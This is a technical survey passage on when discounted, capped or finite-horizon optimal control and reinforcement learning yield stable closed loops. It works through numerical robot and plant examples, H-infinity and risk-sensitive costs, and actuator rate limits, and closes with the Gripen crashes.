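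You et al. demonstrate that learning methods which only reduce the error in the Bellman equation can also converge to a solution that gives an unstable loop. They avoid this by using a neural network whose output cannot be negative. For a linear plant with n states, the Bellman equation generally has at least (2n choose n) quadratic solutions, which is 184,756 for ten states. Without discounting, only one of them gives a stable loop. For a = 2 and r = 10, the undiscounted solutions are p = 31.3, which gives a closed-loop factor of 0.48, and p = −0.3, which gives 2.07. With γ = 0.3, both solutions give an unstable loop.

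### A policy that destabilises a stable plant

So far the plant was unstable and the policy did too little about it. In an example from de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, the plant is stable and the optimal policy makes it unstable:

x₁(t+1) = −0.97·x₁(t) + 2u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 3.88·x₁(t) + 0.97·x₂(t) − u(t)

The cost per step is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². Without control, the eigenvalues are 0.97 and −0.97, so the state decays slowly. Under the optimal policy, the state does not decay for any discount factor γ between 0.02 and 0.12. It does decay below 0.02, where the policy hardly acts, and above 0.12, where the later effects of the policy's commands carry enough weight in the discounted cost.

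At the intermediate value γ = 0.1, the policy is approximately u = 0.21·x₁ + 0.014·x₂. A positive command lowers x₂ immediately but raises x₁ by twice as much, and one step later the plant adds 3.88 times that increase to x₂. In the plant itself, x₁ affects x₂ but x₂ does not affect x₁. The policy creates a feedback loop by responding to x₂ with a command that changes x₁, and the state grows by about 2% per step.

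A stabilising gain can cost almost as little as the optimal one. De Brusse and colleagues computed the stabilising gain closest to the optimal gain, and from the initial state (1, 1) its cost was within 0.1% of the optimum for every γ. Sixteen other initial states gave similar results. A second method, which minimises an upper bound on the cost, produced stabilising gains that cost up to 30% more. Nobody is likely to train a robot with γ = 0.1, so the example matters mainly because it shows that optimal control can make a plant less stable than it was without control. It also shows that increasing γ can destroy stability before restoring it.

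With a known linear model, anyone can check stability by computing the closed loop's eigenvalues. A learning algorithm may have only an estimate of the value function, so de Brusse and colleagues compare tests based on V:

| Test | Range of γ certified in the example |
|---|---|
| V falls at every step of the real loop | 0.97 to 1 |
| A relaxed matrix inequality in V, without a Lyapunov function | 0.30 to 1 |
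| γV plus some quadratic correction falls at every step | below 0.02 and above 0.12 (exact) |

The second test shows by contradiction that every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. The third is exact because it allows the correction to be negative in some directions, as long as the sum stays positive. The first test misses most of the stable range here, but it is nearly exact for another two-state plant, to which Gaitsgory and colleagues apply it. There it certifies every γ above 0.334, and the loop is stable above about 0.312. Between those values, the loop is stable although V rises at some states.

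### How close to 1 is close enough?

A cruder condition needs only an upper bound on V, and it also covers nonlinear plants. Suppose that V(x) is at most C times the lowest possible one-step cost at x. Gaitsgory and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is stabilising if

C < 1/(1 − γ)

because the present cost is then always above the average (1 − γ)·V(x). Each step multiplies V by at most (C − 1)/(γC), which is below 1. Discounting can only lower V, so a C that works without discounting works for every γ. If such a C exists, the optimal policy is therefore stabilising for all γ above 1 − 1/C.

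For a = 2 and r = 10, C is 31.3 and the condition guarantees stability only for γ above 0.968, while the true threshold is 0.476. A designer who relies on the condition will often use a larger γ than necessary.

Training rarely finds the exact optimum. Westenbroek and colleagues show that a policy still stabilises the system if its cost exceeds the optimum by at most δ times the one-step state cost and C + δ < 1/(1 − γ). With C = 31.3, δ can be nearly 69 at γ = 0.99 but only 2 at γ = 0.97. So a larger γ also allows the policy to be further from optimal, although it makes training harder.

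Discounting also reduces the tolerance for model error in one way, but it can increase it in another. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) guarantees stability when the losses from discounting, a finite planning horizon and model error add up to less than 1. The discounting loss is B·(1 − γ), where B plays the role of C. For a pendulum with B = 9.6, this loss is 0.48 at γ = 0.95. The guarantee still allows a larger model error than at γ = 1, because discounting also reduces the effect of prediction errors that build up over time. The condition is sufficient for stability, so this comparison doesn't show how much error would actually make the pendulum fall. The example's model error is also only about 1.5 parts in a million, because it comes solely from approximating the pendulum's equations numerically.

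Another option is to keep γ small and change the cost. Westenbroek and colleagues add the change in a candidate Lyapunov function W to the cost at each step. In the scalar example with W = w·x², this has the same effect on the policy as adding w·(1 − γ)/γ to the weight on x². At γ = 0.3, any w above 5.3 makes the optimal policy stabilising. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves local exponential stability for a related discounted cost, which includes a penalty when a Lyapunov function falls too slowly.

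*Asymptotically stable control problems by infinite horizon optimal control with negative discounting* (2020) proposes weighting the future more than the present. In the linear case, the √γ argument then implies that a controller with finite cost is stable. For example, if γ = 1.21 and the cost is finite, the closed-loop factor must be below 1/1.1, so the state eventually shrinks by at least 9% per step.

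The weak guarantee is useful as a starting point because a learning method that needs a finite cost can begin with a small γ and a controller that does not stabilise the plant, then raise γ as the controller improves. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) uses discounting to handle unstable plants when the sensors do not measure the whole state. In *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, De Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024) keep γ fixed and improve the policy repeatedly. If the optimal policy stabilises the plant strongly enough, they can calculate how many rounds are sufficient to get from a non-stabilising policy to a stabilising one.

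### Random disturbances and recurrence

In these results the state goes to zero, which it cannot do if random pushes keep arriving. For linear plants, *Stability Analysis of Stochastic Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the mean squared state stays bounded, either for all γ close enough to 1 or for one given γ. For nonlinear plants with random inputs, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property related to recurrence. A set of states is recurrent if almost every run returns to it infinitely often.

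The designer first chooses a bounded set of initial states, a small margin and a small failure probability. The theorem then guarantees a number of steps T and a threshold for γ such that, for every γ above the threshold, the state reaches a target region within T steps, except with the chosen failure probability. The target region depends on the strength of the random inputs and on how far the policy is from optimal, and the margin enlarges it slightly. A companion result bounds the state over any chosen number of steps, again with high probability.

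An analogy from earlier work illustrates the property. A robot that walks over random rough ground will eventually fall with probability 1, but until then it keeps returning to certain walking postures. With γ close enough to 1, the expected time to failure is long. This is useful to know about a walking robot, but it is much weaker than the robust-control guarantee.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the difference in value between any two given states must stay bounded as γ approaches 1, even if the value function itself grows without limit. Second, a low running cost must imply that the state eventually becomes small, since otherwise the state could diverge in a direction that the cost doesn't measure. With further continuity assumptions, the result also holds under small errors in the model, the measurements and the commands.

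### Bounded rewards and finite episodes

Many reinforcement-learning tasks have bounded rewards, which limit the penalty for diverging even when γ is close to 1. The robot that crashed after 300 steps with a return of 95.1 benefited from such a limit. To show the effect on stability, we cap the state cost of the scalar plant, so that each step costs min(x², 1) + 10u², with a = 2 and γ = 0.99.

The total discounted penalty for doing nothing is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, however far the state goes. The control effort needed to bring the state back to zero adds a penalty of at least 29.9·x(0)². From any initial state beyond 1.83, doing nothing therefore has the smaller penalty, and the best policy never brings the state back. Raising γ to 0.999 moves this limit to 5.8, but for every γ below 1 there are initial states from which the best policy never brings the state back.

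This is why results for bounded costs are usually "semiglobal", meaning that for any bounded set of initial states, a large enough γ guarantees stability. *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost* proves such a result for nonlinear plants and applies it to bounded costs. The restriction to a bounded set matters even for a robot that always starts upright, because a hard enough push can move it to a state from which recovering no longer lowers the discounted cost.

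Finite episodes exclude every cost after the last step. If training runs last 1,000 steps, a state that grows by 0.1% per step is only 2.7 times its initial size at the end. Controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, apply the first command and then plan again also exclude costs beyond their planning horizon. For a = 2 and r = 10, with no discount and the original uncapped cost, a controller that adds up the costs of three steps lets the state grow by 37% per step. With four steps, it shrinks the state by 15% per step.

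*Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control* observes that work on discounted costs mostly concentrates on optimality and "largely ignores stability". It gives conditions under which replanning controllers are stable. In the 2026 result of Moldenhauer and colleagues, the loss from a finite horizon of N steps is B²·e^(−N/B), which falls quickly once N is several times B. For their pendulum, the guarantee holds only if the controller plans ahead at least 45 steps, or 4.5 seconds.

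## When does a bound on cost carry stability with it?

A diverging state can have a finite cost if the cost is discounted, capped or computed over a finite horizon. Without any of these, a finite cost can prove that the loop is stable, and some kinds of cost also prove a stability margin.

### Finite undiscounted cost

Take the robot with a = 2 and b = 1 again, and let each step cost x² + u² with no discount. With u = −k·x, each step multiplies the lean by 2 − k, so the total cost from a lean of 1 is

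J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (2 − k)²)

for k between 1 and 3, and infinite otherwise. An endless sum of squared leans can be finite only if the lean goes to zero, so every k with a finite cost stabilises the robot.

A bound on cost implies stability only if every unstable motion adds to the cost. Suppose x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 1.1·x₂(t) + u(t), and each step costs x₁² + u². The best command is always zero and the total cost is 1.33·x₁(0)², while x₂ grows by 10% per step. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rules out such cases by assuming detectability, which means that any motion that doesn't affect the cost dies away by itself. The runs must also excite every motion, since a robot that starts exactly upright and is never pushed has zero cost under any k.

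A bound on this cost even carries a small stability margin. If the total cost from a lean of 1 is at most C, then 1/(1 − (2 − k)²) is at most C too, so the factor 2 − k has magnitude at most √(1 − 1/C). The best gain is k = 1.618, with a cost of 4.24. Knowing only that cost, we can conclude that the factor is at most 0.874 and that any error in a below 0.126 is harmless. The true factor is 0.382, so the real margin is much larger. (Doyle's LQG controllers escape this argument because their cost puts no direct weight on some directions of the state.)

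The same reasoning also applies to a set of uncertain plants. If a controller's undiscounted cost is finite for every plant in the set, and the cost detects every unstable motion, then the controller stabilizes every plant in the set. This is the simplest case in which a robust-value guarantee implies robust stability.

### Why descent on the LQR cost keeps the loop stable

Reinforcement-learning methods usually improve a controller in small steps, so it matters whether the intermediate controllers are stable too. For LQR, the cost keeps them stable because it rises to infinity as k approaches 1. It is 4.24 at the best k, 11.6 at k = 1.1 and 102 at k = 1.01. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls a cost coercive if it goes to infinity whenever the controller approaches the edge of the permitted set or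 its parameters grow without limit.

Suppose a search starts at k = 1.1, where the cost is 11.6. Every controller with a cost of 11.6 or less lies between 1.1 and 2.58, at least 0.1 from either edge of the stabilising range, so a step shorter than 0.1 cannot leave that range. If the step also lowers the cost, the new controller is also at least 0.1 from either edge, and the same argument applies to the next step.

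A gradient step that is too long can still leave the stabilising set. The slope of the cost at k = 1.1 is −98.6, so a step size of 0.02 moves the controller to k = 3.07, where the robot is unstable. Hu and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays in the stabilising set if the step size is below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature of the cost among controllers no worse than the first. Here L is about 2,000, so the limit is about 0.001. They also note that when the gradient has to come from experiments, the estimates contain errors, and the slightly altered controllers that the learner tries must also be stabilising.

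When a bound on cost guarantees stability, it does so only for the nominal plant. The controller with k = 1.1 stabilizes that plant, but the loop becomes unstable if the motor loses 10% of its strength.

The link between bounded cost and stability can also fail when the sensors measure only part of the state. Hu and colleagues point out that rescaling an LQG controller's internal variables can make its parameters arbitrarily large without changing its cost. The cost also doesn't always grow without limit as a controller nears the edge of the stabilising set. For example, if the plant is stable by itself, a controller can have one internal variable that neither receives the sensor signal nor drives the motor, and that variable can come arbitrarily close to instability without changing the cost.

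### The gain bound as a game

The H-infinity norm limits how much a loop amplifies pushes, and a game turns this limit into a statement about cost. An adversary picks the pushes, collects the robot's cost and pays g² per unit of push energy, so the payoff is

Σ x(t)² − g²·Σ w(t)²

Suppose the robot starts upright. If the gain from push to lean is at most g, no pushes give a positive payoff, so the adversary can do no better than not pushing, and the value of the game is zero. If the gain exceeds g, some pushes give a positive payoff, and doubling those pushes quadruples the payoff, so the value is infinite.

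For a robot that starts with a lean x, the value is p·x² for some number p. Let each step multiply the lean by c. The adversary's best push is w = p·c·x/(g² − p), which gives

p = 1 + c²·g²·p/(g² − p)

provided that p is below g². This equation has a real solution only if g is at least 1/(1 − |c|), the gain found in the first section. For c = 0.5 that gain is 2.

| Price factor g | Game value from a lean of 1 (c = 0.5) |
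|---|---|
| very large | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.42 |
| 2.1 | 1.68 |
| 2.01 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 2 |
| below 2 | infinite |

The first row gives the ordinary cost, without pushes. At g = 2 the best push is 0.5·x, which exactly cancels the robot's recovery. A push proportional to the lean has the same effect as an error in the coefficient a, so the same calculation covers both disturbances and model errors.

We design a controller by minimising the game's value over k. We add u² to the cost again, and the gain now refers to both x and u.

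| Price factor used in the design | k | Cost without pushes | Gain from push to x and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (LQR) | 1.618 | 4.24 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 1.809 | 4.43 | 2.55 |
| 2.5 | 1.909 | 4.68 | 2.37 |
| approaching 2.236 | 2 | 5 | 2.236 |

No controller has a gain below 2.236. By the small-gain theorem, a loop with gain G stays stable for all errors in a and b with √(Δa² + Δb²) below 1/G. The tolerance 1/G rises from 0.325 under LQR to 0.447 in the last row, and the cost on the nominal plant rises by 18%.

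The first part of that improvement, from designing for g = 3, raises the cost only 4.7% above LQR's. Lee and colleagues prove bounds on this extra cost that shrink as 1/g⁴ as g grows. The extra cost stays small for plants that the motor can easily push in every direction, but is large when disturbances strongly excite some motion of the LQR loop. They also show that a controller with a finite game value stabilises the nominal plant, again assuming detectability.

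### Exponential cost and relative entropy

Risk-sensitive control replaces the average cost with

(2/β)·log E exp((β/2)·Σ cost)

divided by the number of steps, where β sets the aversion to risk. For small β this is approximately the mean cost plus β/4 times its variance. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, set out the link with the game: for a linear plant with Gaussian pushes, the same controller solves both problems when β = 1/g².

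The costs in the two problems also become infinite at the same point. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) restates a 1988 result by Glover and Doyle that the risk-sensitive cost is finite only for stabilising controllers whose gain is below 1/√β. With c = 0.5, Gaussian pushes of variance 1 and a cost of x² per step, the average cost is 1.33. The risk-sensitive cost is 1.55 at β = 1/9, approaches 2.77 as β approaches 1/4, and is infinite for β above 1/4.

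The pushes are Gaussian, so the probability density of a sequence of them is proportional to exp(−½·Σw²). Some sequences produce leans with almost 4 times the energy of the pushes, and for these the exponential cost contributes a factor of nearly exp(½·β·4·Σw²). If β is above 1/4, this factor grows faster than the density falls, so the average is infinite.

The exponential cost also bounds the ordinary expected cost under other distributions. Let P be the assumed distribution of runs and Q another. The relative entropy D(Q, P) is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For any total cost C,

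E_Q[C] ≤ (2/β)·log E_P exp(βC/2) + (2/β)·D(Q, P)

This follows from rewriting the average under P as an average under Q, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) cites the Donsker–Varadhan formula, under which the exponential cost equals the highest value, over all Q, of the expected cost minus the relative-entropy penalty. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) uses the corresponding game, where an opponent chooses the transition law at each step and is penalized by its relative entropy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) relates the same duality to the entropy penalties common in reinforcement learning.

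For Gaussian pushes, the relative-entropy penalty equals the adversary's quadratic penalty. Shifting the mean of a push from 0 to m, at variance 1, gives a relative entropy of m²/2. With β = 1/g², the penalty is 2g²·m²/2 = g²·m².

Now suppose the true value of a differs from the model's by Δ. The next lean shifts by Δ·x, at a price of g²Δ²x². If R is the risk-sensitive cost per step and S the true average cost, the inequality gives

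S ≤ R + g²Δ²·S, and so S ≤ R/(1 − g²Δ²) whenever |Δ| < 1/g

The argument applies first to runs of finite length, where S is certainly finite. With g = 3 and Δ = 0.2, the bound is 2.42 and the true average cost is 1.96. An expected-cost bound therefore proves stability for every plant in an interval, with the same tolerance of 1/g as the small-gain theorem. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* derives an inequality of the same form and compares its factor g² with the gain in H-infinity control.

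This result depends on the Gaussian assumption. If fair coin flips set each push to +1 or −1, this robot's lean never exceeds 2, so the exponential cost is finite for every β and implies no limit on the gain. The inequality still holds, but it covers no error in a, because even a tiny error moves the next lean to a value that has probability zero in the model, which makes the relative entropy infinite.

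### One cost bound for a whole set of plants

In guaranteed-cost control, the designer looks for a single function V of the state that decreases by at least the current cost at every step, for every plant in the uncertainty set. Summing these decreases shows that the total cost is at most V at the initial state. V is also a Lyapunov function for every plant in the set, so it establishes both the cost bound and stability.

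For the robot in the first section, with k = 0.7, the closed-loop factor lies between 0.16 and 0.84. The function V = 3.40·x² satisfies the condition for all these plants, since 3.40·(1 − 0.84²) = 1. Each of them therefore has a total cost of at most 3.40·x(0)², counting x² per step. If random pushes of variance 1 keep arriving, V rises by at most 3.40 per step on average, which also bounds the average cost. Robust H2 design minimises a bound of this second kind. (The square of a loop's H2 norm is its average cost under white noise.)

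The game supplies such a V for small-gain errors. Its equation for p implies that, whatever the push,

V(next) ≤ V(now) − x² + g²·w², with V = p·x²

If a is off by at most d, the error acts as a push no larger than d·|x|, so V falls by at least (1 − g²d²)·x² at each step. The total cost from a lean of 1 is then at most p/(1 − g²d²). For c = 0.5 and d = 0.2, this bound is 2.22 with g = 3. Choosing g = 2.32 lowers it to 1.96, which is the exact cost of the worst plant.

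A single V that works for every δ may not exist, even when each fixed δ gives a stable loop. In the two-state loop of the second section, δ multiplied one state by 0.9·(1 + δ) and the other by 0.9·(1 − δ). The loop was stable for every fixed δ between −1 and 1, and from the state (0, 1), the sum of squared states stays below 5.6 for all of them. No single V can prove this, because it would also rule out the growth that appears when δ alternates. A designer who knows that the plant is fixed can let V depend on δ, which makes the search harder.

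### A finite cost at the edge of the robust set

Mixed H2/H-infinity design is meant to combine a low average cost with a gain limit. The average cost is measured on the nominal plant, and the gain limit guarantees stability for the other plants considered. Neither the ordinary cost nor the mixed cost has to become infinite at the gain limit, so a search that lowers the cost can cross the limit and lose the initial controller's robustness.

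We can see this in the robot example by limiting the gain to x and u to g = 3. The controllers that satisfy this limit have k between 1.640 and 2.196. The LQR optimum, k = 1.618, is just below this range, so a search that starts at k = 2 and lowers the LQR cost eventually leaves the range. Every controller in the search stabilises the nominal plant, and the cost doesn't reveal the crossing because it is 4.24 on both sides of k = 1.640.

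A common remedy is to minimise the game's value p, which bounds the LQR cost from above and depends on the gain limit. For the robot, p reaches its minimum of 4.62 at k = 1.809. It rises to only 5.76 at the lower edge and 7.24 at the upper edge, and is infinite beyond them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the costs used in mixed design need not be coercive, using a one-state example in which p approaches 3.38 at the edge.

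The barrier argument for LQR then fails. If a search starts at k = 2.19, its initial p is 6.80, which is higher than at the lower edge, so the controllers that improve on this starting point extend to that edge. The slope at k = 2.19 is 37.8, so a gradient step with step size 0.02 lands at k = 1.43. This step lowers the LQR cost from 6.01 to 4.50 but raises the gain from 2.97 to 4.03, above the limit.

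Zhang and colleagues study three algorithms: ordinary policy gradient, natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton. Natural policy gradient removes from the gradient a factor that measures how strongly the worst pushes excite the loop, and Gauss–Newton also divides by a curvature. They prove that, with exact gradients and a limited step size, natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton keep every controller within the gain limit and converge to the best one. Starting from k = 2.19, Gauss–Newton with its largest permitted step moves k to 1.931, then 1.821, then 1.809.

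The proof uses the old controller's V to certify the new controller. At its largest permitted step, the Gauss–Newton method chooses the command that minimises the present cost plus the worst-case value of the next state under the old V. The new controller therefore does at least as well against the adversary as the old one, and its gain cannot exceed g. A small change to V then shows that the gain is strictly below g. An arbitrary step that lowers the cost does not guarantee this bound on the gain.

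Zhang and colleagues left open whether ordinary policy gradient can preserve the limit with some fixed step size. In one experiment, they started it with a gain within 0.001% of the limit, and it broke the limit even with a step size of 10⁻⁷. That starting point was extreme, so the failure mainly confirms that the proof for LQR does not carry over. Policy gradient converged in several other examples.

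On a three-state plant with a gain limit of 1, controllers from HIFOO, an existing design package, ended with an average gain of 2.87 over 100 trials, while the natural-gradient and Gauss–Newton controllers averaged 0.81. MATLAB's solver also met the limit on this plant, but it returned no solution for the much larger plants in the comparison.

Learning without a model is harder, because the original proof allows the distance from the edge to become arbitrarily small, and sampling errors could then push the controller past it. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this for tasks of fixed length, proving that its methods preserve a certain level of robustness throughout learning if they have enough samples.

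Another option is to minimise the gain itself. Hu and colleagues report that the H-infinity norm is a coercive cost when the sensors measure the full state and the cost weights every state and command. Lowering it can therefore both keep the loop stable and increase its tolerance. However, the gain often has a corner at its minimum. For the robot, the slope jumps from −1.34 to 3.13 at k = 2, so ordinary gradient descent need not settle there and the search needs methods for nonsmooth functions.

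*Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to designs where the average cost and the gain limit concern different signals. For example, the cost might weight lean most heavily and the limit motor effort, although the limit must give some weight to every state and command. The paper proves that every point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum, so a search cannot get stuck at a poor controller. The edge of the permitted set consists exactly of the controllers whose gain equals the limit, and the cost is continuous up to that edge.

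With two different signals, however, there may be no point inside the set where the gradient vanishes. The lowest cost then lies on the edge of the set, and a search that works well will approach it. Pai and colleagues show that a suitable interior point exists if the gain limit is loose enough. Either way, their cost bounds the average for the nominal plant only, so a designer who needs a cost bound for the other plants has to calculate it separately.

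### When the average grows but the runs die out

Expected cost can be infinite even when almost every run converges. Suppose the motor is erratic, and each step multiplies the lean by 0.5 or 1.6 with equal chance. The mean factor is 1.05, so the average lean grows by 5% per step. But a typical run has about equal numbers of the two kinds of step, and each pair multiplies the lean by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. By the law of large numbers, the lean tends to zero in almost every run.

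After 100 steps starting from a lean of 1, the average lean is 131 and the median is 0.000014. Only 2.8% of runs end with a lean above 1. About 0.3% end above the average, and these runs account for nearly all of that average.

A loop is almost surely stable if its state tends to zero with probability 1, and mean-square stable if its expected squared state tends to zero. This loop is almost surely stable, but it is not mean-square stable because its expected squared lean grows by a factor of (0.25 + 2.56)/2 = 1.405 per step. Its expected quadratic cost is therefore infinite, even with a discount factor of 0.9. A finite expected cost would guarantee almost sure stability if the cost were the undiscounted sum of squared leans, because that sum would then be finite on almost every run and the lean would tend to zero.

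A designer may still be right to reject this robot for its infinite expected cost. In 15% to 21% of runs, the lean reaches at least ten times its initial size before dying out, and in 3% to 4% it reaches a hundred times. With random pushes added, the average squared lean grows without limit, although every run keeps returning to small leans.

Mean-square stability is itself weaker than stability for every plant in a set, as other pairs of factors show:

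| Factors, equally likely at each step | Growth of the expected square per step | Typical factor per step | If the larger factor persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | lean shrinks |
| 0.5 or 1.2 | 0.845 | 0.77 | lean grows by 20% per step |
| 0.5 or 1.6 | 1.405 | 0.89 | lean grows by 60% per step |

In the middle row, the expected undiscounted cost from a lean of 1 is 6.5, yet a motor that sticks at the factor 1.2 makes the robot fall. The cost is finite because the factor is drawn afresh at every step. Drawing it once per run, as in the randomised training described earlier, makes the expected cost infinite. A designer who randomises the motor during training therefore needs to know whether the real motor's factor varies from step to step or stays fixed throughout a run, because a finite expected cost under fresh draws doesn't prove that the loop is stable when the factor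 is fixed.

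## Which failures does each guarantee rule out, and which does it leave open?

A designer who has proved a guarantee still needs to know which accidents remain possible. The table compares four guarantees: a stability margin, a gain bound for every plant in a set, a lower bound on expected return over a set, and a lower bound on the return of every single run. Returns are discounted, each proof is correct, and the real plant belongs to the set except in the row about plants outside it. "Limited" means that the guarantee gives a numerical bound on how bad or how likely the failure can be.

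| Failure | Stability margin | Gain bound over a set | Expected return over a set | Every run's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing oscillation | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if fast and the cost has no cap | Ruled out if fast and the cost has no cap |
| Slow divergence | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open | Open |
| Large temporary excursion | Open | Limited | Limited on average | Limited |
| Breach of a physical limit | Open | Ruled out for small disturbances | Probability limited, if the reward records it | Ruled out early in the run, if the reward records it |
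| Rare catastrophic event | Open unless the set includes it | Open unless the set includes it | Probability limited | Ruled out early in the run |
| Actuator saturation | Open | Open | Covered if the model includes it | Covered if the model includes it |
| Plant outside the set | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Badly chosen reward or weight | No effect | Stability still holds | Open | Open |
| Poor performance in a stable loop | Open | Limited | Limited | Limited |

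### Fast and slow growth

The first two rows are simple for the robust-control guarantees, because stability rules out growth at any speed. Whether a bound on return rules out growth depends on how fast the growth is. With a cost of x² per step and γ = 0.99, a finite bound on the discounted cost rules out only growth in x faster than about 0.5% per step.

Slower growth can satisfy an expected-return bound. A lean that starts at 1 and grows by 0.3% per step reaches 20 after 1,000 steps, yet its discounted cost is 247, compared with 100 for a lean that stays at 1 forever. Bounding every run instead of the average doesn't rule out this failure, because the lean grows in the same way on every run. If the reward is capped, even fast growth can satisfy the bound when it starts late enough, as with the robot that crashed after 300 steps.

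### Large excursions in a stable loop

A stable loop can exceed a limit before it settles. Take

x₁(t+1) = 0.8·x₁(t) + 5·x₂(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.8·x₂(t)

Both poles are at 0.8, so every run converges to zero. But starting from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, x₁ goes to 5, 8, 9.6, 10.24 and 10.24 over the first five steps before it begins to fall. A component that breaks when x₁ reaches 10 would therefore break at step 4.

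The stability margins for these coefficients don't measure how high x₁ peaks. Either decay factor can rise by 25% before the loop loses stability, and the coupling of 5 can change to any value without destabilizing it. Raising the coupling to 50 makes x₁ peak at 102 but leaves the poles at 0.8.

The gain bound does reveal the problem. A steady push of 1 on x₂ holds x₂ at 5 and x₁ at 125, so the gain from that push to x₁ is 125. Our starting state is equivalent to a single push of 1 on x₂, so x₁ can never exceed 125. That bound is correct but twelve times the true peak. An engineer whose limit is 20 would have to calculate the peak directly to show that this start is safe.

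The bound is more useful for the robot in the first section, where the gain of 6.25 also applies to peaks. No push of up to 1.6 can therefore take that robot past a limit of 10.

The excursion's effect on the return depends on the penalty for crossing the limit. Suppose the two-state loop earns 1 for every step with x₁ at or below 10, and γ = 0.99. If the run continues after the excursion, the loop loses only two rewards and the return is 98.1 out of 100. If crossing the limit ends the run, the return is 3.9. In that second case, a guaranteed return of 95 on every run would rule out the excursion, while an expected return of 95 would only limit how often it happens.

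### When the motor reaches its limit

The margins of the robot with a = 2 and k = 1.5 assume that the motor can deliver any force the controller asks for. Suppose it can't:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 1

If the lean x is above 1, even the strongest possible correction leaves it at 2x − 1 on the next step, so the excess over 1 at least doubles at every step. A robot that starts at 1.001 passes 1,000 within 20 steps under any controller. The controller with k = 1.5 brings the robot back from leans smaller than 1. Changing to k = 2 raises the tolerated motor error from a third to a half but doesn't change the range of recoverable leans.

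Disturbances can now cause a fall too. According to the linear equations, a steady push of 0.4 makes the lean settle at 0.8 when k = 1.5. With the limited motor, the same push takes the lean from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4, and it keeps growing.

Stein (2003) explains in *Respect the Unstable* that bounded control can stabilise unstable plants only locally, whether the bound is on the size of the command or on how fast it can change. Treating the limit as a model error doesn't help, because a saturated motor acts like a weaker one, and its effective strength approaches zero as commands grow. To pass a small-gain test, the robot would have to stay upright with the motor off.

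A return calculation doesn't need a linear model, so the designer can include the motor's limit in the transition law. If the pushes are Gaussian, the lean has some chance of passing the point of no return, however small their variance. The expected discounted cost is then infinite for every controller when the cost is x² and γ = 0.9. The calculation therefore reveals a danger that the linear margins don't capture, provided that the designer included the limit.

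*Respect the Unstable* also describes a real design with both problems, the X-29 research jet. The aircraft was so unstable that small step commands overshot by about 100% in Stein's simulation. When he added a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move, slightly larger commands made the simulated aircraft diverge.

A rate limit is especially dangerous because it adds delay. If the controller commands an oscillation that needs r times the actuator's maximum speed, the actuator moves back and forth in a triangular wave. It reverses only when the command crosses its present position. For r above about 1.9, its lag φ satisfies

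cos φ = π/(2r)

When a command calls for twice the available speed, the lag is 38 degrees. At four times, it is 67 degrees, more than the phase margin piloted aircraft usually need. Because the lag depends on the size of the command, a linear analysis doesn't show it. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) notes that flight-control designs often account for limits on magnitude but ignore limits on rate.

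### The Gripen crashes

Two crashes of the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is unstable without its flight computer, involved this kind of lag. Saab, its manufacturer, described both in *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (AGARD, 1995), the record of a NATO meeting. The designers required the aircraft to respond to the stick in less than 100 milliseconds, and flight tests measured delays of 70 to 90. In the second crash, the delay between the pilot's pitch command and the aircraft's pitch acceleration rose to around 800 milliseconds after the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

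The second crash happened during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK) reconstructed it in *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993). Coming out of a slow, steep turn, the pilot briefly moved the stick fully to the right, and the aircraft rolled past level. The pilot corrected to the left and forward, which drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed. Each correction then took effect too late, and the aircraft began to oscillate in roll and pitch. It was uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after the recovery from the turn began, and the pilot ejected unhurt.

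The pilot and the automatic stabilisation shared control surfaces, so the pilot's large commands left too little movement for stabilisation. SHK describes the resulting behaviour as almost binary, with the aircraft flying normally until it went out of control without warning. The cockpit had a warning for rate-limited surfaces, but it had a built-in delay of about a second, so it appeared too late for the pilot to correct the motion.

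Engineers already knew that this version of the software allowed the aircraft to stall out of control. They judged the margin sufficient because they didn't expect a pilot to fly in a way that would cause it. SHK found this judgement reasonable but thought the known effects of rate limits should have prompted a deeper analysis. In Saab's own simulations, handling became very poor when the control surfaces spent more than about 2% of the task at their maximum speed.

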